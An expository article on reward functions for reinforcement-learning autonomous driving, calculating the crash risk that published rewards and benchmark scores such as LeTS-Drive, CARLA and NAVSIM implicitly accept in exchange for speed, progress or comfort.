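Knox and colleagues compare the two indifference points with how far people in the United States drive between crashes. They take crash rates for each age group from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which counts drivers' involvement in police-reported crashes per 100 million miles. Drivers aged 16 and 17 have the highest rate, and Knox and colleagues multiply it by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of that age. This factor is for a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more and comes from a 2007 conference paper by Peck, Gebers and colleagues.

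Knox and colleagues chose these groups because American law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so Americans presumably accept the first level of risk and reject the second. The crash rate above which society would rather keep a driver off the road should then lie between the two groups' rates. They call these very rough bounds. Americans may also let young people drive because everyone has to learn at some age, which wouldn't justify the same crash rate in a commercial product.

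Both rewards fall far below the lower bound. According to Knox and colleagues, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward. That ratio implies that their teenager drives about 2,000 km between crashes. The intersection reward's 0.11 km per crash is about 1/18,000 of that distance. The CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points to put its indifference point at the teenager's crash rate.

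The estimate for the teenager is rough. The first preprint gave the ratio as 4,666 instead of 2,000, with the same 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. That implies the teenager drives about 4,800 km between crashes, more than twice the later estimate.

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that alcohol raises everyone's crash risk by the same factor. Researchers usually estimate such factors by comparing drivers who crashed with drivers who didn't. *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* describes one such study in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. The researchers gathered data on drivers in 2,871 crashes. For each driver, they sampled two others who passed the same place at the same time a week later. If alcohol is more common among the drivers who crashed, the size of the difference indicates how much it raises the risk. The result applies to the mix of drivers in the sample,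 few of whom were probably 16 or 17.

The factor is probably too low for teenagers. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* suggests two reasons why young drinking drivers have a higher crash risk. Alcohol probably impairs a novice's ability to avoid a crash more than an experienced driver's, and people under 21 who drink and drive were probably already greater risk-takers. The factor is also the same for every BAC above 0.08, whether a driver is just over that level or several times over it.

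The human figures include only crashes that the police recorded, whereas the simulator figures include every contact, even at walking pace. People also drive much of their distance on open roads, while the LeTS-Drive car drives all of its 40 metres in a crowd.

All of these problems make the gap between the reward and the teenager look larger than it is, but they would have to be enormous to close it. Even if the teenager crashed ten times as often as estimated, and a kilometre through a crowd were 20 times as dangerous as an average one, driving that crashed ten times as often as the teenager would still be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward. Even the figure for a collision at 30 km/h, 32 km per crash, is only about a sixtieth of the teenager's.

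The safest age group is also less certain. Knox and colleagues report that drivers aged 50 to 60 travel farthest between crashes, while the AAA Foundation rates drivers aged 60 to 69 safest by most of its measures. This difference affects only the top of the human range, and both rewards fall well short of that.

### What the parked car scores

Knox and colleagues expect their qualitative results to hold under other assumptions. For the two rewards that pass the preference-ordering test, the results depend most on when the parked car's episode is assumed to end. Both rewards penalize elapsed time, so a parked car scores lower the longer its episode lasts. The table shows the accepted crash probability for several time limits, and for a parked car that scores 0 because no episode was started. All figures are calculated with the other assumptions unchanged.

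| Parked car | Isele and colleagues | LeTS-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 0 | 7% | never drives |
| 20-second limit | 17% | a trip takes longer than this |
| 60-second limit | 35% | 1.2% |
| 120-second limit | 62% | 3.8% |
| 300-second limit | any | 12% |

In the intersection task, Isele and colleagues gave the car a limit of 60 seconds instead of 20 when other objects blocked its view. With that limit, the accepted crash probability is about 35% if a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds. The reward fails the preference-ordering test with any limit above 202 seconds. LeTS-Drive also fails the test, but only if the parked car has to wait more than 39 minutes.

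If a parked car scores 0, LeTS-Drive never ranks driving above parking, because even a perfect trip returns −31.4. With a 32-second time limit, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once in about 4,000 trips, or once per 159 km. With a 31-second limit, parking scores higher than a perfect trip. We could make the reward look as strict as we like by choosing a limit between 31 and 32 seconds.

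This is a serious problem for the figure of 1.02 km per crash. Someone who wants to cross town loses something if the car stays parked, and a reward could account for that loss with a bonus for arriving. LeTS-Drive has no such bonus, so the time penalty accumulated up to the 120-second limit has to represent the loss. But that limit is only where the simulation stops, and Cai and colleagues don't use trips that run out of time to update the learner's estimates of future reward. The reward can be used to work out how much slower driving is worth accepting to avoid a crash, but it wasn't designed for judging whether the trip is worth making.

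The seven failures are much more robust. If we set the parked car's score to 0, all seven rewards still score the crash higher, and the smallest margin is 174.8 points, for Wang and colleagues' reward. All seven also still fail when we apply the discount factors that Knox and colleagues list. If we exclude the racing game, six of the remaining eight rewards fail.

One of the seven does depend on when a parked car's episode ends. Toromanoff and colleagues give a stationary car a partial score for speed, because the score falls gradually as the car's speed gets further from the target. Knox and colleagues end the parked car's episode after 10 seconds, when it has 25 points. In four minutes it would collect about 600 points and score higher than the crash. But the actual training rules end an episode when a car stands still with no obstacle or red light in front of it, so 10 seconds is already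 generous to the parked car.

Parking in the middle of the task makes no sense for the highway reward, because the slowest permitted speed is 40 km/h and stopping on a highway would be dangerous. Knox and colleagues therefore assume that the owner can choose not to send the car out, for a return of 0. They also had to guess the length of a time step, because the highway paper's first author didn't know it. At their guess of 30 steps per second, driving half a kilometre at full speed earns 675 points, while the crash penalty is 10. The reward would pass the test only if the simulator took fewer than about one step every two seconds.

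### Hints that make a crash score higher

Another of the eight checks is for reward shaping that isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers reward or penalise hints about how to drive, such as overtaking, steering straight, staying in the centre of the lane and having the turn signal on. They consider two more papers arguable and find no such hints in the remaining four, which include LeTS-Drive and the intersection paper.

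Eight of the 13 are among the papers studied closely. None of the eight separates its hints from what the designer wants, and none discusses whether the hints change the best policy. Only Jaritz and colleagues discuss a harmful effect. Their racing cars didn't find the best line around the track, partly because they were rewarded for staying in the middle.

Hints can also change how a crash compares with staying parked, even when the designer adds them for safety. Wang and colleagues' reward gives the car points for its distance from other vehicles, up to about 7.5 per second on an empty road. In the halfway crash, the car collects 225 points this way before it hits anything. Without this term, and with the parked car scored at 0, the crash returns −50 and a success returns about 100. The reward then passes the preference-ordering test, although a car maximizing it would still accept a crash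 on two trips out of three. With the term included, the crash returns 175 and the reward fails.

It is hard to tell from the papers how much of this affected the trained cars, because only three of the eight report the return their policies achieved. The others use different measures, such as success rate.

### What the rewards leave out

Knox and colleagues also checked each reward against a list of eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people and the environment outside the car. Each of the ten rewards they examined in detail omits at least one. Knox and colleagues call this check highly subjective, because a term in a reward can cover part of an item. For example, LeTS-Drive penalizes time and acceleration, which together come close to penalizing fuel use. The acceleration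 penalty also covers some of the passengers' discomfort, but not their fear when a car brakes later than they would have, even if it does so safely.

The rewards most often include time, collisions and progress. When one of these is missing, the trade-off can change in ways that the comparison with parking doesn't show. The original CARLA reward has no penalty for time. Without discounting, two cars that reach the goal score the same, apart from a few points for their speed at the end. A car gains 1.5 points by arriving at 60 km/h instead of 30, but loses 502 by crashing halfway. The faster trip therefore improves the expected score only if the crash probability is at most 0.3%, even though the same reward gives a guaranteed crash a higher score than staying parked. Discounting restores a reason to hurry, because points earned sooner count for more.

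A missing comfort term has the opposite effect on safety. The intersection reward has no penalty for hard braking, so it never favors extra crash risk for a smoother ride. It also permits any amount of hard braking to save a fifth of a second.

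## What a crash costs in seconds of driving and in comfort

A car already on the road usually has to choose whether to slow down, wait for a gap, brake hard or carry on, and rarely whether to drive or park. So a reward that ranks a crash above staying parked, as seven of the nine surveyed rewards do, can still give the car a good reason to slow down for a pedestrian. The strength of that reason depends on how much reward the car loses in a crash compared with a short delay or a rough stop.

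### The crash penalty in seconds

As a first step, the table divides the crash penalty in each of seven reward functions by the reward at stake in one second of driving. We calculated these ratios from the formulas, speeds and time steps in the appendices by Knox and colleagues.

| Reward | Crash penalty | Reward at stake per second | Penalty in seconds | What the reward counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
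| Cai and colleagues (LeTS-Drive), at 1.35 m/s | 2,326 | 1 | 2,326 (39 minutes) | time |
| Isele and colleagues | 10 | 0.05 | 200 | time |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 | 7.5 | 7 | distance from other vehicles |
| Min and colleagues | 10 | 30 | 0.3 | speed |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 49 | 0.2 | speed |
| Liang and colleagues (CIRL) | 100 | 600 | 0.17 | speed |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | matching a target speed |

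The other two rewards are more extreme. In the original CARLA reward, the penalty for total damage to the car equals the reward for about a millionth of a second of driving at 60 km/h, and the racing reward has no collision term.

The seconds mean different things in different rows. LeTS-Drive and the intersection reward penalize time, so their figures measure delay. A crash at the intersection loses as many points as arriving 200 seconds late. Chen and colleagues mainly reward speed. Their car earns back the crash penalty in a fifth of a second of driving, but a car that arrives a second late doesn't necessarily lose 49 points, because it may collect most of them later. The highway reward from Min and colleagues gives points only for speed above 40 km/h. On a track of fixed length, this equals 2.7 points per metre minus 30 points per second, so each second of delay reduces the reward by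 three times the crash penalty.

Wang and colleagues' reward gives the car no reason to hurry on an empty road. The car earns about 7.5 points per second for its distance from other vehicles, and it chooses its own desired speed. By the survey's formula, the car earns about 550 points on a 1 km trip at 60 km/h and about 1,000 at 30 km/h.

When a reward adds its terms without weights, the size of each term determines how much it counts. Abouelazm and colleagues list 13 publications that use such a sum, and object that it gives safety the same weight as progress. But in the four of those publications that appear in the table, the crash penalties range from 0.17 seconds to 39 minutes of driving, a factor of about 14,000.

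### When slowing down pays

The table leaves out the forfeited reward, which is the future reward that a car loses because a crash ends the episode. We can add it with a short calculation. Suppose the car can carry on, with crash probability p, or slow down, which costs L points and lowers the probability to q. Let C be the crash penalty and V the future reward if the car survives. The two options have these expected values:

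carry on = (1 − p) × V − p × C = V − p × (V + C)

slow down = V − L − q × (V + C)

Slowing down has the higher value when

(p − q) × (V + C) > L

In words, the crash risk removed, multiplied by the penalty plus the forfeited reward, must exceed the reward lost by slowing down.

In Chen and colleagues' reward, the future reward that a crash forfeits is much larger than the crash penalty. The car makes a decision every 0.4 seconds and earns 19.6 points per decision at its best speed of 5 m/s. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, its future reward on a long road is 19.6 / (1 − 0.99), or 1,960 points. The crash penalty adds only 10 points to that loss. Slowing by 1 m/s for one second gives up 10 points, so it is justified only if it reduces the crash probability by at least 10/1,970, or about 0.5 percentage points. If the penalty were the only loss from a crash, slowing down would be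 justified only if it turned a certain crash into a certain escape.

Half a percentage point of extra crash risk is still a lot for one second of slightly faster driving, because a car that took that extra risk every second would crash about once per kilometre.

If a crash doesn't end the episode, the car doesn't forfeit the rest of the episode's reward by crashing. Only the penalty then deters crashes, and 10 points would be far too little.

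### How discounting changes the rate

Much of that half a percentage point comes from the discount factor. The speed term gives 10 points for each metre covered, at any speed. A car that slows by 1 m/s for a second falls one metre behind, but it still gets the 10 points for that metre at the end of the route. Without discounting, slowing down reduces the total reward only by the time penalty for arriving 0.2 seconds later, which is 0.2 points.

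Knox and colleagues assume a 125-metre route for this reward. Without discounting, a crash halfway along it lowers the total reward by 622.5 points, so the slowdown raises the expected total if it reduces the chance of a crash by more than about 1 in 3,100, or 0.03 percentage points. With discounting, the points that the slowdown postpones count for less, and the reduction must again be about 0.5 percentage points, roughly 16 times as large.

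Discounting has a larger effect when it applies more often. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, all future steps together are worth 100 steps at full value. Toromanoff and colleagues use steps of a tenth of a second, so that is only 10 seconds of driving. Rewards further ahead still count, but for little. Chen and colleagues apply the same factor every 0.4 seconds, which gives about 40 seconds. CIRL uses a factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, which gives about one second. Under CIRL's factor, a crash three seconds ahead counts for 4% of its full penalty, although even a hard stop from 60 km/h takes more than two seconds.

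The next table applies the condition to a one-second wait. Each figure is the crash probability above which waiting gives a higher expected reward than driving on. The table assumes that the car is halfway along its route, that driving on risks an immediate crash, and that waiting removes all of that risk. It ignores the time needed to stop and start again.

| Reward | Without discounting | With the discount used in training |
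|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Isele and colleagues | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| CIRL | 0% | 56% |

CIRL has no penalty for time. Without discounting, waiting lowers the total reward only if the car runs out of time, so it is otherwise worth waiting a second to avoid any risk of a crash. With the discount used in training, the same wait raises the total reward only if the crash it avoids is more likely than not. LeTS-Drive uses a discount factor of 1, which means no discounting, so the rate at which it trades crash risk against time stays the same.

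Designers usually choose the discount factor to help the algorithm learn, but it also affects the trade-off between crash risk and speed. If Toromanoff and colleagues raised their factor from 0.99 to 0.999, a crash would forfeit about 1,000 points of future reward instead of 100. Slowing by 1 m/s for a second loses 0.9 points under their reward, so to be worthwhile it would have to reduce the chance of a crash by 0.09 percentage points instead of 0.9.

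Discounting also favours braking late if that would prevent the crash equally well. The car loses points as soon as it slows down, while the crash this prevents may be several seconds away. For a crash five seconds ahead, the threshold under Toromanoff and colleagues' reward rises from 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

Toromanoff and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having the simulator lower the target speed for red lights and obstacles, using information that the car has only during training. When the target falls, braking earns points instead of losing them. The rates above therefore apply only to dangers that the target speed doesn't reflect.

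### Where the forfeited reward runs out

The reward a car forfeits by crashing is an unreliable substitute for a crash penalty because it shrinks as the trip goes on. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, without discounting, a car that crashes loses 1,235 points at the start of the 125-metre route, 622.5 halfway and 59 with one second left. Hitting a pedestrian near the destination therefore loses the car about a twentieth as many points as hitting one at the start. A large bonus for arriving would keep the loss from shrinking so far, since the car forfeits the bonus wherever it crashes.

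Rewards that penalize time work differently. In LeTS-Drive, a crash stops the time penalties, so a car that crashes at the halfway mark avoids about 16 points of them. The crash penalty is 2,326 points, so the net penalty for crashing hardly changes along the route.

A blocked road is a harder case because a car that can't get past has no future progress to lose by crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues write that a car stuck behind a static obstacle may score better by hitting it than by waiting, because the penalties for lost progress add up. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, the car loses 1 point per second of waiting and 10 for a crash, so without discounting the crash scores higher whenever the wait would last more than 10 seconds. Under LeTS-Drive, hitting the obstacle at almost no speed loses 500 points, as much as waiting just over eight minutes. Under the intersection reward, a wait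 would have to last 200 seconds, longer than an episode, to match the crash penalty.

If the obstacle will eventually move, the reward from the rest of the trip favors waiting. But the learner needs information that the obstacle will move, or must at least have encountered enough obstacles that did.

### Penalties that depend on the crash

With a flat crash penalty, slowing down has value only if it makes a crash less likely. If the penalty grows with impact speed, slowing down also has value when the car may not be able to avoid the crash.

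LeTS-Drive's penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, so its price in seconds rises steeply:

| Speed at impact | Penalty as delay |
|---|---|
| almost 0 | 8 minutes |
| 10 km/h | 2.3 hours |
| 30 km/h | 19 hours |
| 50 km/h | 54 hours |

Suppose a car slows from 30 to 25 km/h over 100 metres. It loses 2.4 seconds, or 2.4 points, and the penalty for a collision falls by about 21,200 points. Slowing down therefore pays if the chance of a collision on that stretch is above one in 8,800, even if the lower speed does nothing to prevent it. (These are calculations from the formula. LeTS-Drive's own car averaged only about 5 km/h.)

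Squaring the speed makes physical sense because a moving car's energy also grows with the square of its speed. Abouelazm and colleagues also consider speed practical to use, because a car can measure its own speed, whereas the damage from a real collision is extremely hard to calculate. But the car's own speed is an imperfect measure of harm. A self-driving car travelling at 30 km/h gets the same penalty for hitting a pedestrian as for touching the bumper of a car moving at 28 km/h. If the self-driving car is standing still when someone else drives into it at high speed, the penalty is only the minimum of 500 points.

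Some rewards instead vary the penalty by what the car hits, but the reward the car forfeits by crashing can shrink the relative difference. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, the penalty is 50% larger for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist than for hitting a vehicle, but a car that crashes also loses the 25 points for arriving. It therefore loses 40 points in total for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 35 for hitting a vehicle, a difference of only 14%. The car also forfeits points for speed and progress, which makes the percentage difference even smaller.

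### Charging for near misses

Reward functions still commonly penalize only the collision itself. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) finds only a few studies that add penalties for near misses, a short time to collision, or a short headway (the gap to the vehicle in front). These penalties help a learner notice danger before it crashes, but they also change how heavily the reward weighs risk, because a car often has a near miss just before a collision and is penalized for both.

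*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an unusually large near-miss penalty. Its basic reward subtracts 200 points for a collision and adds the car's speed in metres per second at each step, with a penalty above 8 m/s. Tang and colleagues attribute this reward to Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, although the collision penalty in the survey's version is 10. They subtract another 200 points at every step in which the time to collision with a vehicle ahead is below a threshold, or 50 points if the vehicle is to the side.

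One step of driving too close to the car in front therefore carries the same 200-point penalty as hitting it. Ten such steps lose 2,000 points, and a collision at the end loses only 200 more. The reward strongly discourages getting into danger, but once the car is in danger, a collision makes little difference to the total.

Knox and colleagues treat this kind of overlap as a warning sign, because two terms that measure the same outcome can give it too much weight and make their combined effect hard for the designer to follow. The researchers suggest moving the shared part into its own term or keeping it in only one of the existing terms. This advice doesn't fully fit near misses, because a near miss is partly an outcome in its own right. It frightens passengers and other road users even if nobody gets hurt. A modest penalty could represent that fear, since a fraction of a second of it hardly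 seems as bad as a crash.

The test results are mixed. Tang and colleagues trained a car in one simulated town and tested it in three others, with and without the near-miss terms and a small term for smooth steering in the reward. With the added terms, the average safe driving distance fell from 220 to 91 metres in one town and from 123 to 50 in another, but rose from 144 to 195 in the third. In all three towns, the car completed a larger share of the time steps in its episodes and stopped leaving the road.

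A more hesitant car would produce this pattern, since it would last longer and cover less ground. Tang and colleagues mention the "conservatism" of the added terms and use recordings of human driving to reduce it. But they don't report collision rates separately, and their settings list only ten evaluation episodes, so we can't tell from the results whether the car hit anything less often.

### What a comfort term measures

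Driving rewards have no standard term for comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss the industry standard for measuring it, which is based on the vibration reaching a passenger's spine. They consider it impractical for a car that changes passengers often or drives empty, because it depends on the passenger's age and height. Of the publications they review, six penalise strong acceleration or braking, three penalise jerk, and two penalise hard braking specifically. Others penalise large steering angles or steering back and forth. Nine have no comfort term.

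The form of the term matters as much as its weight. Take a car that stops from 10 m/s, either gently at 2 m/s² over 5 seconds or hard at 8 m/s² over 1.25 seconds. Four plausible comfort terms rank the two stops in three different ways:

| Quantity the term adds up | Gentle stop | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent braking | 5 | 1.25 |
| Size of the deceleration | 10 | 10 |
| Squared deceleration | 20 | 80 |
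| Changes in deceleration | 4 | 16 |

A term that counts time spent braking favours a hard stop over a gentle one. A term that adds up the deceleration gives the same total for both stops, because the total is the speed the car loses. Only the last two terms favour the gentle stop.

LeTS-Drive's smoothness term applies the same penalty to every step of braking, however hard, so the total depends on how long the car brakes. The term may reduce needless changes of speed, but it penalizes a long, gentle stop more than a short, violent one.

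The car loses 0.1 points for one acceleration event and about 2,326 for a collision at its average speed, so it should accept the event if doing so lowers the crash probability by more than about one in 23,000. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that penalties for hard braking may conflict with safety. The conflict is negligible at ratios like this one, but it becomes serious when the comfort penalty is large relative to the total points lost in a crash.

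A steering penalty can be large enough that a car would accept some risk of a crash rather than swerve. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid an obstacle, holding a steering angle of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) for ten steps at 8 m/s. In Tang and colleagues' basic reward, the terms for steering angle and lateral acceleration together subtract about 43 points. If the car has 100 more steps of driving ahead at full reward, a crash loses it about 990 points without discounting. The swerve then raises the expected reward only if it lowers the crash probability by more than 4 percentage points, so a car maximising this reward would accept a 1-in-25 chance of a crash to avoid one sharp swerve. The near-miss term penalises danger too heavily, but this more than offsets the excessive penalty on evasive steering, because a swerve that ends the danger a single step sooner avoids a loss of 200 points.

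Chen and colleagues' reward penalizes steering far less. Holding the same angle for a second subtracts 0.45 points, about 1/4,400 of the roughly 1,970 points subtracted for a crash.

Penalties for changing lanes can be too small to matter or can conflict with other terms in the reward. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues subtract 0.01 points for a lane change, the same amount the car loses by driving 1% below its desired speed for one two-second step. Min and colleagues subtract 0.25 points for a lane change but add 0.5 for overtaking, so an overtake with one lane change gains 0.25 points before counting any gain in speed. With their training discount, a car at full speed loses about 110 points by crashing, so the 0.25 points alone offset an extra crash risk of about one in 440.

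### Too little comfort, or nothing else

Discounting already favours late braking. Without a comfort term in the reward, only the extra crash risk discourages a car from approaching every junction at speed and braking at the last moment.

Comfort terms still seem less common than speed terms. For research in the CARLA simulator, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists four papers with a jerk penalty, five with a braking term and three with a lane-change term, compared with 13 that penalise speed.

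At the other extreme, *Optimizing ride comfort through deep reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicle control* (Abdellah, Ghoniemy and Hegaze, 2025) trains a car on comfort alone. The reward subtracts penalties for vertical acceleration, forward and sideways jerk, and rough steering. It has no term for progress or collisions, so a car that never moves gets the best possible score. A crash is penalized only for the jolt it causes, and if it ends the episode, the car receives no later penalties.

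Abdellah and colleagues report 44% less acceleration with their reward than with one that favors speed. That may reflect smoother driving, but a car that barely moved would also accelerate less, and they report no speeds, distances or collision rates. They also cite a study of passengers in which discomfort rose with acceleration but fell with jerk. If that result holds more widely, the jerk penalties in this and many other rewards may do little for comfort. Abdellah and colleagues leave the terms of their reward unweighted so that all count equally, but as with the unweighted sums above, larger penalties still count for more.

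*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a newer design that separates comfort from crashes. It rewards speed and penalizes jerk and quick changes in steering. Collisions, leaving the road and a continuous measure of nearby danger are scored separately, and training has to keep the long-run total of that score under a limit. The weights on speed and smoothness then determine how much travel time the car gives up for a comfortable ride, while the limit determines how much danger it may accept for more speed or comfort.

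## The rates implied by rewards and scores in use since 2024

The rewards that Knox and colleagues surveyed date from 2017 to 2020, and most of them add up several terms. Some newer designs use only two terms, multiply terms together, or let whoever runs the trained system set the weights. The same calculations work for all of these rewards. Every accepted crash probability below is calculated from a published formula, while the crash rates of trained systems are those reported in the papers.

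Rewards that score some crashes above staying parked are still in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point per unit of forward distance and subtracts 40 for a crash. A car that keeps to the centre of its lane and crashes after more than 40 units therefore scores higher than a parked one. The trained cars reached returns of nearly 200, so a car that crashed halfway through such a drive would also score higher than a parked one.

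### A reward between −1 and 1

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, train a planner to imitate recorded human drivers and then improve it with reinforcement learning in a learned model of traffic. The reward for a whole trajectory has two cases:

- no collision: the progress rate, which is the car's progress relative to the human driver's, capped at 1
- collision: −1

Guo and colleagues left out other terms because too many signals complicate training. They kept the progress term because a planner could otherwise avoid collisions by driving very slowly.

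A car that stands still scores 0. A car that makes full progress but crashes with probability p averages (1 − p) − p, so it scores higher than standing still if p is below 50%. Raising progress from 0.8 to 0.9 gives an average of 0.9 − 1.9p, which is an improvement if the added crash risk p is below 5.3%, or about one scenario in 19.

The trained planner crashed far less often than that. It collided in 1.68% of scenarios in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic, when the other vehicles could react to it. It collided in 2.04% of scenarios in nuPlan, a similar benchmark, when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

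Most of the improvement over imitation came from the planner's critic rather than from the reward. The critic is a separate network that predicts whether a proposed move will lead to a collision. If the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the planner proposes another move. On Waymax, imitation alone gave a collision rate of 2.34%. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 2.20% with the critic switched off and to 1.68% with it on.

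Guo and colleagues also tested different thresholds, and their results show how much progress the car has to give up to avoid more crashes. The planner could revise each move up to five times. The last column contains the results of applying their reward formula to the published averages.

| Critic threshold | Collisions | Progress | Average reward (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.00% | 94.7% | 0.908 |
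| 0.75 | 1.68% | 94.2% | 0.910 |
| 0.70 | 1.47% | 77.5% | 0.749 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 prevents about one crash per 310 scenarios and reduces progress by half a point. Lowering it again to 0.70 prevents one more crash per 480 scenarios but reduces progress by another 17 points. At 0.70 the critic detects 93% of upcoming collisions, but about four in five of its alarms are false, so the car repeatedly changes its plans unnecessarily.

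Guo and colleagues chose a setting of 0.75, which also scores highest under their reward. A planner with 77.5% progress would score lower than the chosen one even if it never crashed. The crash penalty would have to be about 78 instead of 1 for the strictest setting to score highest.

They consider the small loss of progress acceptable because safety should take precedence over marginal gains in efficiency. But the reward hardly reflects that priority. On Waymax, the imitation-only planner has a calculated average reward of 0.912, slightly above the final planner's 0.910, although it crashes 40% more often. On nuPlan, the imitation-only planner averages 0.873 and the final planner 0.876. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, so the reward barely distinguishes the two planners.

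### Why multiplying by zero is not an infinite penalty

NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic scenes. *ReactDrive* (2026) gives its standard score as

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collisions", DAC for staying in the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. *CodeWAM* (2026) describes the test as a four-second simulation in which the other road users follow their recorded paths. NC is 0 for an at-fault crash with a road user, 0.5 for one with an object and 1 otherwise. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that TTC and comfort are pass or fail, while progress can take any value from 0 to 1.

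This multiplicative score looks much stricter than a sum. *MomADv2* (2026) says safety violations dominate the final score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) contrasts the multiplied terms with the added ones, which "allow compromise" between goals such as comfort and progress.

Within a single scene, that is right. No amount of comfort makes up for hitting a pedestrian. But the benchmark then averages over scenes, and the compromise comes back. A crash can lose at most the points the car would have earned in that one scene, which is never more than 1. If Q is the score without a crash, then a crash probability of p gives an average of

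(1 − p) × Q = Q − p × Q

Multiplying by zero is therefore the same as subtracting a crash penalty of Q. It would act as an absolute ban on crashes only if the benchmark also multiplied the scene scores together, so that one crash made the score for the whole test zero.

A car that stands still without causing a conflict gets full marks for TTC and comfort and none for progress, or 7/12. A car with full marks everywhere gets 1. We can calculate how much risk of hitting a road user the score accepts for three improvements, with everything else unchanged:

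| Improvement | Crash probability accepted |
|---|---|
| Full progress instead of standing still | 42% |
| Progress of 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 4.3% |
| A smooth ride instead of a failed comfort check, at full progress | 17% |

The comfort rate matters when a hard stop would prevent a crash. Stopping often scores better anyway, because a car that continues into danger fails the TTC check and loses 5 of the 12 points even if it doesn't crash. The comfort rate therefore applies to dangers that the check misses, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a van.

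The score penalizes crashes with objects less. Making full progress scores better on average than standing still as long as the probability of hitting an object is below 83% if the car passes the time-to-collision (TTC) check, or below 59% if it fails.

The score also cannot fall below 0, so nothing that happens after the first serious violation changes it. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by driving onto the pavement, it scores 0 either way, because leaving the drivable area and hitting a pedestrian each set the score to 0. A sum with separate penalties could rank the crash as worse.

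NAVSIM is safer than these rates suggest because of how it measures progress. According to *MomADv2*, the benchmark divides the car's progress by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone and caps the result at 1, so a car gains nothing by going farther than the estimate. If the estimate is good, driving recklessly fast gains little, and the lenient rates apply mainly to scenes where the planner has trouble covering that distance safely.

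The second version of NAVSIM adds factors for driving direction and traffic lights, and more terms to the weighted average. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists the weights as 5 for progress, 5 for TTC, and 2 each for lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. Progress's share of the average falls from 5/12 to 5/16, which lowers the accepted crash probability to 31% for full progress over standing still and to 3.2% for progress of 0.9 over 0.8. The crash factor didn't change, but the score is stricter about crashes because the additional comfort terms reduce the relative weight of progress.

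The second version also does not penalize any violation that the recorded human driver committed in the same scene. This keeps errors in the recordings from lowering planners' scores, but where a recording registers a collision, the planner can collide without losing points.

NAVSIM is mainly used to compare planners, but a planner can also use the NAVSIM score to choose between paths. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes applying the official scorer to each path its planner proposes. A system that uses the score to select paths or learn from them adopts the score's exchange rate. Researchers adopt it indirectly when they pick the version of their system with the highest benchmark score.

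### One return for 3.2 seconds of driving

*Beyond Policy Support* trains a planner on recorded driving without a simulator. Its reward multiplies progress by the quality factors described earlier, and training evaluates driving in chunks of 32 steps, each a tenth of a second long. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre at any point in a 3.2-second chunk, the return for the whole chunk is −5, and training counts no reward after that chunk.

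The rate depends on how many points the car can earn per step. This calculation assumes a maximum of 1, which fits a progress term normalised by speed. With the training discount of 0.99 per step, a perfect chunk is worth 27.5 points, and perfect driving after it is worth another 72.5. The 5-point crash penalty equals the reward for half a second of perfect driving, so nearly all the loss from a crash is forfeited reward.

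On these assumptions, over one chunk, driving at full reward beats standing still as long as the crash probability is below 26%. For a car that normally earns 0.8 points per step, earning 0.9 for one chunk justifies a crash risk of up to 3.1%. These limits would be 85% and 9.2% if the learner counted no later reward. Lowering the assumed maximum reward to 0.1 points per step would have a smaller effect, reducing the 3.1% to 2.1%.

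Evaluating whole chunks gives a crash in the third second of a chunk the same −5 as one in the first tenth of a second, so discounting within the chunk doesn't reduce the penalty for the later crash.

*Beyond Policy Support* reports overall nuPlan scores but no separate crash rate. On one standard set of scenarios with reactive traffic, the planner scored 84.3 out of 100. nuPlan sets a scenario's score to zero for a serious collision, so at most about 16% of scenarios can have included one. The same network trained on the same data by pure imitation scored 82.4. Training also penalises the planner for departing from the recorded drivers' behaviour, so those drivers' caution may matter as much as the reward.

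### Crash weights as an input

All the rates so far are fixed before training starts. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Gigaflow, in which the rate varies between simulated drivers. Gigaflow trains by self-play, in which one network controls all the road users in a simulation and learns from all their experiences. The reward includes terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for these terms, and the network receives those weights as inputs along with the driver's view of the road.

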